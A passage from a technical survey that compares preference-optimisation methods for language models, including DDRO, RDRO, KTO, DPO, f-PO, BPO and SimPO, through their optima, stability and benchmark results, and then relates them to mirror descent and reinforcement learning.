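E₊ log(1 + g_θ) + E₋ log(1 + 1/g_θ).

When α = 0.5, this equals −E₊ log π_θ − E₋ log q_θ plus a constant. The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the good responses. The second fits q_θ to the bad responses, which lowers their probability under the policy because π_θ and q_θ must average to the reference model.

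### Statistical consistency

A method is statistically consistent if its result converges to the true target as the amount of data grows. For DDRO the target is p⁺. The divergence is zero only if g_θ equals p⁻/p⁺ wherever good responses occur, and the formula for g_θ then makes π_θ equal to p⁺. To extend this to finite samples, Higuchi and Suzuki bound the expected squared difference between the two. The bound shrinks to zero under these conditions:

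- the mixture assumption holds, with one α for all prompts;
- the good and bad examples are independent samples from p⁺ and p⁻;
- the policy can represent p⁺, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss;
- the model ratios stay in a bounded range where the generator is strongly curved and the loss has a limited slope;
- the set of possible policies is not so flexible that it can fit random noise at any sample size.

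The mixture assumption replaces the Bradley–Terry model as the claim about where the data come from. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, supervised fine-tuning on the good responses alone also converges to p⁺, without the mixture assumption. The bad responses are therefore not necessary for consistency, but they can make learning from limited data more efficient.

Higuchi and Suzuki motivate DDRO with a cycle of equally strong preferences among three responses, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce. But if the three pairs are equally common, each response wins as often as it loses, so p⁺ and p⁻ are identical and DDRO's target is the reference model. DPO has the same optimum because it fits equal rewards to the three responses. DDRO avoids a mismatch with the cycle by discarding the information about which response beat which.

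The bound is also extremely loose for language because it contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability of any good response. If m is 10⁻⁴⁰, the factor is 10⁸⁰.

### Where the ratio becomes unbounded

The ratio p⁻/p⁺ that DDRO estimates has no upper limit where good responses are rare, and neither does its inverse where bad responses are rare. The inverse causes the larger problem in training because 1/g_θ sets how much a bad label counts relative to a good label on the same response.

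When α = 0.5 and the policy has already reached p⁺, the slope of the loss with respect to C's log-probability is −1 for each good label on C and +19 for each bad label. These contributions cancel because good labels on C are 19 times as common as bad ones. The next table changes how often annotators call C bad, while half of all responses remain good.

| C labelled bad | p⁺/p⁻ | p⁺/π_ref |
|---|---|---|
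| 5% | 19 | 1.90 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.998 |
| Never | Infinite | 2 |

In the third row, one bad label on C affects the gradient as much as 999 good ones. Most batches contain no such label, but the few that do produce very large gradients. The policy can also overshoot by making a response more than twice as likely as it is under the reference model, in which case q_θ is negative and the loss on a bad label is undefined. A 100-token response passes this limit if each token becomes 0.7% more likely.

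Higuchi and Suzuki observed spikes in the gradient and suppressed them by applying the function log σ to each example's loss. They also added a KL penalty to the objective but left it out of the gradient calculation, so it had no effect on the updates.

The smoothing changes the optimum. In the example, the smoothed loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4, whereas their probabilities under p⁺ are 0.20, 0.42 and 0.38. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency theorem therefore does not cover the loss DDRO uses in practice.

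### Relative density ratio optimisation

Their alternative, relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO), compares p⁺ with the mixture instead of with p⁻:

r = p⁺ / ( α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻ ).

The denominator is never smaller than α p⁺, so r never exceeds 1/α, as the last column of the table shows. Under the mixture assumption the denominator is π_ref, so the model ratio is simply r_θ = π_θ/π_ref. With the logistic generator, the loss is

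- (1 + α) log(1 + r_θ) − log r_θ for a good response,
- (1 − α) log(1 + r_θ) for a bad response.

The slope with respect to the log-probability lies between −1 and α for a good response and between 0 and 1 − α for a bad one. When the policy equals p⁺ in the example, a bad label on C still counts 19 times as much as a good one. But the slopes are now 0.33 for the bad label and −0.017 for the good one, so the imbalance comes from a small weight on the good labels, and no single example can dominate a batch. Good responses stop gaining probability when r_θ reaches 1/α.

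This stability doesn't change the target, p⁺, as long as the mixture assumption holds. If the assumption fails, RDRO has a different target. Suppose the labelled responses come from another model, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and annotators judge them as before. Then 70% of the responses are good, and the good responses are distributed as 0.06, 0.40 and 0.54. With α = 0.7, RDRO would have to multiply the reference probabilities by 0.29, 1.00 and 1.36, but the products sum to only 0.71, so no policy can match all three ratios. Minimising the logistic loss gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.38 and 0.33, so A's probability is almost five times its share of the good responses.

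This is the usual case because the reference model did not write most of the responses in public datasets. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the share of good responses can vary between prompts, and suggest estimating α separately for each prompt.

The paper also proves an error bound without the factor 1/m², but the proof uses a limit on how fast the loss changes with r_θ as if it applied to π_θ. Converting between the two introduces a factor of 1/π_ref, which the published bound omits. The bound also measures error in absolute probability. If no response has a probability above 10⁻⁴⁰, the squared error is below 10⁻⁸⁰ even for a policy that never writes a good response, so a small error is weak evidence that the policy is good.

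### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

The most established method for unpaired data, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), does not estimate a density ratio explicitly. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the loss is

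- 1 − σ( β( log(π_θ/π_ref) − z₀ ) ) for a good response,
- 1 − σ( β( z₀ − log(π_θ/π_ref) ) ) for a bad response.

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of KL(π_θ‖π_ref). To save compute, KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and treats it as fixed when updating the policy.

In KTO, an example has the most influence when its log-ratio is near z₀, and almost none when the log-ratio is far from z₀ in either direction. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect in KTO, whereas they get nearly full weight in DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, but warn that it may also prevent KTO from learning correct examples that are hard to learn. They recommend DPO for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier pairs and for binary feedback.

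Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that KTO's optimum favours responses for which p⁺ exceeds p⁻ and gives the others no probability. This target differs from both p⁺ and DPO's optimum. In the example, KTO would give A no probability and keep B and C, but the paper's formula gives B and C the same infinite multiplier, so it does not determine how probability is split between them.

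The same tendency appears when annotators disagree about a pair. With β = 0.1 and a 60% majority, DPO's optimum still makes the minority's choice more likely if the reference model favours it by more than 58 to 1, whereas KTO keeps shifting probability towards the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that resolving disagreements in the majority's favour conflicts with many theories of fairness.

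### Experiments with unpaired data

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO did significantly better on the 7B and 30B Llama models. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. A 7B Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. With only one response per prompt, which halved the data, KTO still scored 50.0%.

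In one evaluation, people compared answers from Mistral 7B, trained on the OpenAssistant dataset of conversations, with the dataset's own answers. They preferred the model's answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons when it was trained with KTO, and in 62.1% when it was trained with DPO. In another test, on Llama 7B, KTO outperformed DPO even when 90% of its good examples were removed and the remaining ones were given more weight.

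Higuchi and Suzuki tested DDRO on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B. They compared it with KTO and binary classifier optimisation (BCO) on a version of UltraFeedback with unpaired labels, and with DPO on a paired version. BCO trains the policy's log-ratios to classify responses as good or bad. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval instructions, judged by Llama 3 70B and corrected for length.

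| Model | KTO, unpaired | BCO, unpaired | DDRO, unpaired | DPO, paired | DDRO, pairs split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 42.8% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 49.3% | 57.4% | 58.9% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 66.4% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

DDRO beat DPO by 4 to 8 points, although it does not use the pairing. KTO's advantage on the unpaired data is 14 to 15 points on every model, though Higuchi and Suzuki describe it as slight. DDRO did better than KTO on TruthfulQA, scoring 21.9% against 17.0% on LLaMA 7B. The mathematics and knowledge tests are not very informative for the Pythia models, which scored about 3% or less on GSM8K and about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

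Takahashi and colleagues used newer models that had already been instruction-tuned, and repeated each run three times. Their unpaired dataset, UF-G, contains 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses. MIX-14K, made by splitting pairs, contains 6,750 of each. The win rates, again corrected for length, are much lower because they are measured against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Data and method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
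|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| UF-G, DDRO | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| UF-G, RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K, KTO | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| MIX-14K, DDRO | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K, RDRO | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Original pairs, DPO | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |

On UF-G, RDRO significantly outperformed both other methods on the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, its results were close to DDRO's. DPO was clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on Llama, so how much the pairing helped depended on the model. During training on UF-G, DDRO moved much further from the reference model than RDRO, as the exaggerated optimum of DDRO's smoothed loss would suggest.

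KTO's poor results here may be partly due to its learning rate. Takahashi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, a tenth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO and that Higuchi and Suzuki used for it.

### Matching good responses or favouring the best

DPO's optimum can be calculated for the same example. Suppose each preference pair consists of one response drawn from p⁺ and another drawn independently from p⁻. The odds that C is the preferred response in a pair with A are then (0.38 × 0.80)/(0.20 × 0.02) = 76. Substituting such odds into the formula for DPO's optimum gives a policy proportional to

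π_ref (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β).

Haldar and colleagues derive the same optimum for BCO but find no closed form for DPO. Under the mixture assumption, p⁺ equals π_ref times the share of annotators who label the response good, divided by α. The last column of the table gives the share of each policy's responses that annotators would label good.

| Policy | A | B | C | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% |
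| p⁺, the target of DDRO and RDRO | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 70% |
| Optimum of DPO and BCO, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 89% |

Matching p⁺ makes sense when the responses come from the reference model and the labels record a clear fact, such as whether a program runs. The target is then the reference model with its failures removed, and the correct answers keep their relative frequencies, which preserves variety. No response becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before, which limits the damage from an occasional wrong label.

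When quality is a matter of degree, p⁺ is a weak target. In the example, a model that matches p⁺ still produces A a fifth of the time, although 80% of annotators reject A. Models trained with DPO and BCO can produce responses much better than the average good response, but these methods depend more on accurate estimates of the odds, because a small β magnifies any error.

Labels derived from rankings can also leave out strong responses. In Higuchi and Suzuki's paired dataset, the good example is the highest-scoring of four responses and the bad one is picked at random, so p⁺ excludes even a close second. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives a condition under which p⁺/p⁻ reflects the true ranking. The ratio of how often a response is the preferred example to how often it is the dispreferred one must be at least as high for higher-ranked responses as for lower-ranked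 ones.

If the good responses come from a fixed collection by other writers, matching p⁺ means imitating those writers, including habits that annotators never judged. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the distribution of answers people give from the reward that describes which answers they prefer. A model built to predict survey responses should match the distribution, including common mistakes. For an assistant, the reward is usually the better target, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would have written.

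## Measured comparisons with DPO and its other generalisations

For training on preference pairs, the two main alternatives to BPO that also include DPO as a special case are f-DPO and f-PO. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty, so its optimal policy differs from DPO's. f-PO keeps DPO's optimal policy as the target but changes how the loss measures the distance to it. Kim and colleagues tested BPO, f-DPO and f-PO in the same experiments.

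### Matching the optimal policy with an f-divergence

Ji, Lu and colleagues proposed efficient exact optimisation (EXO) in 2024. They objected that DPO replaces rewards with log-ratios, which is correct only once the policy is optimal. EXO instead minimises a KL divergence between the policy being trained and the optimal policy. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other f-divergences.

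f-PO compares the distributions

π̂_θ ∝ π_θ^β π_ref^(1−β) and π̂_opt ∝ π_ref exp(r),

where ∝ means "proportional to". They coincide exactly when π_θ is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), which is the KL optimum. An f-divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so every suitable f leads a sufficiently flexible policy to the same place.

The divergence is difficult to compute because it requires a reward for every possible response and a partition function for each distribution. Han and colleagues therefore train a reward model, sample K responses per prompt from the reference model, and normalise within the sample. Response i gets the target probability exp(r_i)/Σ_j exp(r_j). The policy's probability has the same form, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. If the sample contains A, B and C from the earlier example once each, the targets are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while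 the untrained policy gives each response a probability of one third.

Kim and colleagues object that f-PO's guarantee assumes infinitely many samples. The loss needs infinitely many samples to equal the full divergence, but not to have the right optimum. f-PO does need rewards, but if they are exact, two responses per prompt are enough for the loss to be lowest when σ(u) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), as in DPO.

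### What the pairwise shortcut changes

Ordinary preference data contain votes and no rewards. Han and colleagues' shortcut sets the target to 1 − ε for the recorded winner and ε for the loser, with ε = 0.001. If M = σ(u) is the policy's predicted probability that y_w wins, the loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) f( M/(1 − ε) ) + ε f( (1 − M)/ε ).

With f(t) = −log t, this becomes the DPO loss as ε goes to zero. With f(t) = t log t, it is the pairwise version of EXO.

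The shortcut causes trouble when annotators disagree, because each vote now claims near-certainty. DPO averages such votes correctly, but other choices of f generally don't. For EXO, if a share p of annotators prefers y_w, the average loss is lowest at

u = (2p − 1) log( (1 − ε)/ε ) ≈ 6.9 (2p − 1).

IPO's optimal margin on a single pair is 2p − 1, so pairwise EXO has the same target margin as IPO when IPO's β is about seven times smaller than EXO's.

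Kim and colleagues use the Jeffrey divergence, f(t) = (t − 1) log t, to show that the shortcut can shift the optimum. They leave out the ε term, so the loss on a recorded pair is −(1 − M) log M. Averaged over annotators, it becomes

−p (1 − M) log M − (1 − p) M log(1 − M).

The derivative with respect to M is zero when

p = b/(a + b), where a = (1 − M)/M − log M and b = M/(1 − M) − log(1 − M).

At M = 0.8, a is 0.473 and b is 5.609, so p is 0.92. A policy that predicts an 80% win rate at the optimum therefore corresponds to annotators who agree 92% of the time.

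For M = 0.8, Kim and colleagues' formula, p = M^(1−M), gives 0.96. They treat 0.8^0.2 and 0.2^0.8 as the probabilities of the two outcomes, but these add up to 1.23 instead of 1. Their conclusion that the optimum moves is still correct.

However, the omitted ε term is not negligible. The table gives the win probability that minimises each average loss, with ε = 0.001 where the loss includes smoothing.

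| Pairwise loss | 60% majority | 80% majority | 95% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| EXO, smoothed | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon, smoothed | 66% | 94% | 99.8% |
| Jeffrey without the ε term | 56% | 69% | 84% |
| Jeffrey, smoothed | 71% | 92% | 98% |

The Jeffrey loss understates the majority without the ε term and overstates it when the term is included. Kim and colleagues smoothed the labels in their f-PO experiments, so the smoothed rows better reflect what they trained. At β = 0.1 and with an 80% majority, the smoothed Jeffrey loss favours y_w over y_l tens of thousands of times more strongly than DPO does.

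Han and colleagues also trained the reward-model version, with four responses per prompt. In dialogue, it won 63.5% of comparisons against the preferred responses, compared with 56.0% for the pairwise version. On summarisation, it won 60.0%, slightly below the pairwise version's 61.5%.

### Dialogue and summarisation

On dialogue, Kim and colleagues compared the methods with the same set-up as in their tests of λ, using Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic-HH), and GPT-4 as judge on 100 test prompts. Every method started from the same supervised model and used the same β, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 also compared each method's answers with those of the supervised model.

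In the table, entropy measures how varied the model's answers are. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of five answers to the same prompt overlaps, so a lower value means more variety.

| Method | Wins against preferred responses | Wins against supervised model | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 | 0.096 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 | 0.145 |
| f-DPO, KL(π_ref‖π) | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 | 0.088 |
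| f-DPO, α-divergence | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 | 0.123 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 | 0.139 |
| f-DPO, χ² | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 | 0.134 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 51.5% | 68.0% | 2.44 | 0.166 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.53 | 0.154 |
| f-PO, α-divergence | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.30 | 0.168 |
| f-PO, EXO | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.32 | 0.182 |
| BPO, Basu | 51.0% | 75.5% | 2.80 | 0.141 |
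| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 | 0.151 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 | 0.139 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 | 0.132 |

SBA has the highest win rates, and its answers are more varied than DPO's. The other three BPO losses have win rates against the preferred responses within 2.5 points of DPO's, and both of KLIEP's win rates are identical to DPO's. Using a Bregman loss therefore did not by itself improve quality much here.

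The f-PO and BPO losses differ more clearly in entropy than in win rate. All four f-PO losses led to less varied answers than DPO, and none of the BPO losses did. The exaggerated majorities in the previous table may explain this, since a policy that overstates preferences concentrates on fewer responses. This explanation is only suggestive, though, because it assumes many votes per pair and most pairs have only one.

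Han and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for f-PO on Anthropic-HH with the same base model. Their α-divergence version had a win rate of 56.0% against the preferred responses, compared with 51.0% for EXO and 37.0% for DPO. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the same three methods scored 52.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. The two groups used different values of β, sampling temperatures and subsets of the data, and Han and colleagues took their DPO and EXO figures from the EXO paper. DPO's score differs by 11.5 points between the two papers, more than any method's lead over DPO in the table.

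For summarisation, Kim and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For each family of losses, they used the one that had won most often on dialogue. The table gives the results at a sampling temperature of 0.25.

| Method | Wins against preferred summaries | Wins against supervised model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 63.0% | 0.276 |
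| f-DPO, χ² | 46.0% | 60.5% | 0.258 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.5% | 70.5% | 0.302 |
| BPO, SBA | 61.0% | 71.0% | 0.318 |

Measured against the preferred summaries, BPO scores 14 points higher than DPO, the largest gain in the paper. Measured against the supervised model, BPO and f-PO are practically tied. The 14-point gain over DPO is hard to explain, because this run used λ = −0.5, the SBA setting closest to DPO.

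### SimPO and the instruction-following benchmarks

For larger models, Kim and colleagues combined BPO with SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024. Its loss uses length-normalised log-probabilities and no reference model:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and γ is the target margin. Leaving out the reference model saves computation. Dividing by length also brings the training score closer to how systems usually rank text when generating it, which is by average likelihood.

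With Han and colleagues' settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, β = 2.6 and γ = 1.43, the target requires the average log-probability of y_w to exceed that of y_l by 0.55 just to bring the loss down to log 2. The typical token of y_w must therefore be about 1.7 times as likely as the typical token of y_l.

The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own, and a length-controlled win rate corrects for its bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 queries and compares answers with those of an earlier version of GPT-4. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

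| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| KTO | 34.1% | 32.1% | 27.3% |
| ORPO | 38.1% | 33.8% | 28.2% |
| SimPO, older data | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| f-PO with SimPO | 45.3% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| SimPO, newer data | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
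| BPO with SimPO | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

Kim and colleagues believe that 55.9% was the best length-controlled result for any preference-tuned model based on Llama-3-8B. That is 7.7 points above DPO's result, but SimPO accounts for 5.5 of those points and BPO for the other 2.2. Newer training data alone raised SimPO's score by 9 points.

The comparison with f-PO is also complicated by disagreement over which dataset the f-PO model was trained on. Kim and colleagues state that it was the older one, but an appendix by Han and colleagues names the newer one. If Kim and colleagues are right, the ten-point gap between f-PO and BPO is mostly due to the difference in training data. If the appendix is right, Han and colleagues compared f-PO trained on the newer data with SimPO trained on the older data, and f-PO did much worse than SimPO did when trained on the newer data.

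The loss in this f-PO run barely differed from SimPO's. Han and colleagues used an α-divergence with α = 0.99, and at α = 1 the divergence gives the logistic loss. At α = 0.99, the gradient is within 2% of the smoothed logistic gradient for predicted win probabilities between 10% and 90%. The 0.6-point gain over SimPO's older result is therefore more likely to come from other settings or chance than from the divergence.

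Mistral-7B allows a fairer comparison between BPO and f-PO.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| BPO with DPO's ratio | 19.1% | – | – |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| f-PO with SimPO | 23.7% | 22.0% | 16.8% |
| BPO with SimPO | 23.7% | 20.9% | 16.9% |

f-PO and BPO tie on length-controlled win rate, and f-PO is slightly ahead on raw win rate. Here too, f-PO used α = 0.99, so the loss that matched BPO was almost identical to SimPO's. The BPO run mixed SBA with the logistic loss, which brought its loss closer to SimPO's as well.

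### Sampling error, tuning and the judge

The standard error for a win rate on 100 prompts is 5 points if GPT-4's verdict does not depend on the order of the two responses, and 3.5 points if its verdicts for the two orders are independent. The next table uses 5 points for dialogue and summarisation. For AlpacaEval 2, it uses the errors that Kim and colleagues give for raw win rates, which range from 1.0 to 1.5 points, and assumes similar values where they give none. It also treats the errors of the two models as independent.

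| Comparison | Gain from BPO | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, SBA against DPO | 8.5 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Summarisation, SBA against DPO | 14.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3, with SimPO, length-controlled | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3, with SimPO, raw | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, with DPO's ratio, length-controlled | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, with SimPO, length-controlled | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

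By convention, a gain is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. All six gains are positive, which is more encouraging than any single gain. The standard errors may be too large because the models answered the same prompts, but checking this would require the verdict on each prompt. A new test would need about 540 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.5 points.

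These errors account only for the choice of prompts. The published tables give one result per method, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs with different random seeds. That variation could add several more points of uncertainty.

SBA also had more chances than DPO to do well on dialogue. Its 57.0% win rate is the best result from eight values of λ, while DPO had a single run at its default β. The eight win rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, about what sampling error alone would produce. The comparison holds β fixed, but the best β can differ between losses, and Tang and colleagues found that β mattered more than the choice of loss.

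The Mistral result with DPO's ratio has the highest ratio in the table, but it compares models trained with different recipes. Kim and colleagues trained their BPO model with a recipe based on Zephyr, a public chat model, and copied DPO's score from the SimPO paper, so part of the 4-point gain may come from the recipe.

GPT-4's verdicts also have weaknesses. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a man wants to tell an old friend that he can't attend the friend's bachelor party, and mentions that the friend was sometimes absent when he needed him. BPO's summary describes the man as feeling guilty about "not being there when I really needed him", which makes no sense. GPT-4 still preferred it to the dataset's summary, whichever was shown first, citing the inclusion of the feelings of guilt as a strength.

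The dialogue and summarisation win rates are not corrected for length either. In both published summarisation examples, BPO's summary is longer than DPO's, and GPT-4 praises it as more detailed or comprehensive. Two selected examples can't show how often this happens, but longer summaries are one possible source of the 14-point gain.

All these base models date from 2021 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. The evaluations compare their answers with dataset responses of mixed quality or with answers from early versions of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about whether BPO would improve a much stronger model. Trying BPO would at least take little compute, since Kim and colleagues found no difference in training time between it and the other methods, and every run took less than ten hours on four processors.

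### BPO as a baseline in later work

*TokenRatio*, from a different group, tests BPO by using SBA as a baseline for its own token-level method. BPO averaged slightly below DPO on both models and scored lower in 10 of the 12 individual comparisons. Most of these gaps are within sampling error, but together they show no sign that BPO improves on DPO.

This doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured how often a judge preferred the answers. A model can write more appealing answers without solving more mathematics problems. The diversity results conflict more clearly. On 100 prompts from UltraFeedback, *TokenRatio* groups BPO with DPO and TDPO as methods whose answers had become more alike. Kim and colleagues found that SBA made answers more varied than DPO's. The datasets and models differ, and Kim and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than their baselines.

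Chen and colleagues tested other losses derived from density-ratio estimation, including two from a method called DIL. Like DDRO, these losses score each response separately, so they are not BPO losses, but one is based on LSIF. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over six benchmarks was 45.1 for the LSIF version and 43.7 for the other, compared with 44.8 for DPO and 45.5 for SimPO. Each average has a standard error of about 0.8, so the test doesn't show which loss is best.

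Differences between implementations can be much larger. Chen and colleagues' uncalibrated DPO model, based on Mistral-7B, did no better than guessing on ARC. The DPO model in *TokenRatio* scored 59.4%, although it was trained on the same preference dataset and started from a similar supervised version of Mistral.

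## Comparison with reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO was designed to replace a two-stage method in which developers fit a reward model, then train the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Alfano and colleagues describe the two-stage method as superior and the industry standard, but more complex and resource-intensive. Both methods start from the same KL-regularised objective. In the reinforcement-learning method, a Bregman divergence can appear in the update rule.

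### Mirror descent on the three-response example

Reinforcement learning approaches the KL optimum in steps, and mirror descent is an idealised version of those steps. Each update replaces the objective with its tangent at the current policy π_k and subtracts a Bregman divergence from π_k. The new policy maximises

Σ_y g_k(y) π(y) − (1/η) D_Φ(π, π_k), with g_k(y) = r(y) − β log( π_k(y)/π_ref(y) ).

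Here g_k is the slope of the objective, up to a constant, and η is the step size. The divergence keeps the new policy close to π_k, where the tangent approximates the objective accurately.

If negative entropy generates the divergence, the solution is

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(η g_k(y)) = π_k(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp(η r(y)).

Each step therefore moves the policy part of the way back to the reference model and multiplies the result by exponentiated rewards. The table shows two steps with β = 1 and η = 0.5.

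| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| After one step | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| After two steps | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| KL optimum | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

After one step the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(0.5r), and after two steps it is proportional to π_ref exp(0.75r). Each step halves the distance between the exponent and its final value, r.

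Some algorithms drop the penalty for leaving the reference model and penalise only the distance from π_k. Each step then multiplies the probabilities by exp(0.5r). Two steps give the KL optimum for β = 1. A third gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.69, and with further steps the policy approaches always answering C. Because k steps of size η give the KL optimum for β = 1/(kη), stopping early takes the place of the penalty.

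The generator used in the update rule affects the intermediate policies but not the optimum they converge to. With the quadratic generator and η = 0.1, the first two steps give probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.33, 0.31, 0.37), and further steps lead to the same KL optimum. Using the quadratic generator in the penalty for leaving the reference model would instead change the optimum to (0, 0.05, 0.95). Quadratic steps are impractical for language because they converge only if η is small compared with the probabilities involved, which can be 10⁻⁴⁰.

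### What each algorithm keeps fixed

Practical algorithms differ in what they hold fixed during training and what they renew.

| Method | Held fixed | Renewed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and BPO | Pairs, labels, reference model | Nothing |
| Proximal Preference Optimization | Pairs, labels, reference model | Policy snapshot that limits each update |
| Iterated or online DPO | Reward model, sometimes the reference model | Responses and their labels |
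| PPO | Reward model, reference model | Responses, policy snapshot, critic |
| Mirror Descent Policy Optimization | Source of rewards | Responses, policy from which it measures KL |
| Nash mirror descent | Pairwise preference model, reference model | Responses, policy from which it measures KL |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and then takes several gradient steps. A separate network, the critic, helps to estimate the advantage A_t of each token. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) sets out, PPO maximises the sum over tokens of

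min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t) A_t ),

where ρ_t is the token's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample. The clip keeps ρ_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a good token stops gaining once its probability has risen by 20%. The clip is a cheap substitute for the divergence in mirror descent. Mirror Descent Policy Optimization, which Tomar and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the divergence and takes several gradient steps on the mirror-descent objective itself.

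Online DPO applies the DPO loss to newly generated responses. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the policy generates K responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. This process repeats at every training step. Iterated DPO does the same in a few large rounds.

If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, iterated DPO behaves like mirror descent with no penalty for moving away from the original model. With accurate preference probabilities and β = 1, the optimal probabilities in the example's second round are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as for a single round with β = 0.5. The policy drifts further from the original model if the higher-scoring response is always labelled the winner. A reward difference of 0.1 implies a win rate of only 52%, but the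 higher-scoring response is labelled the winner every time, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Nash mirror descent, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model that predicts which of two responses wins, so it doesn't need a single reward for each response and can represent cyclic preferences. Each update raises the policy's chance of beating a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, with a penalty for KL divergence from that mixture. The policy approaches an equilibrium that no other policy can beat once the KL penalty is included, which is a different target from DPO's. In the three-response example with β = 1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, because win probabilities vary less than the rewards do.

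### Proximal Preference Optimization

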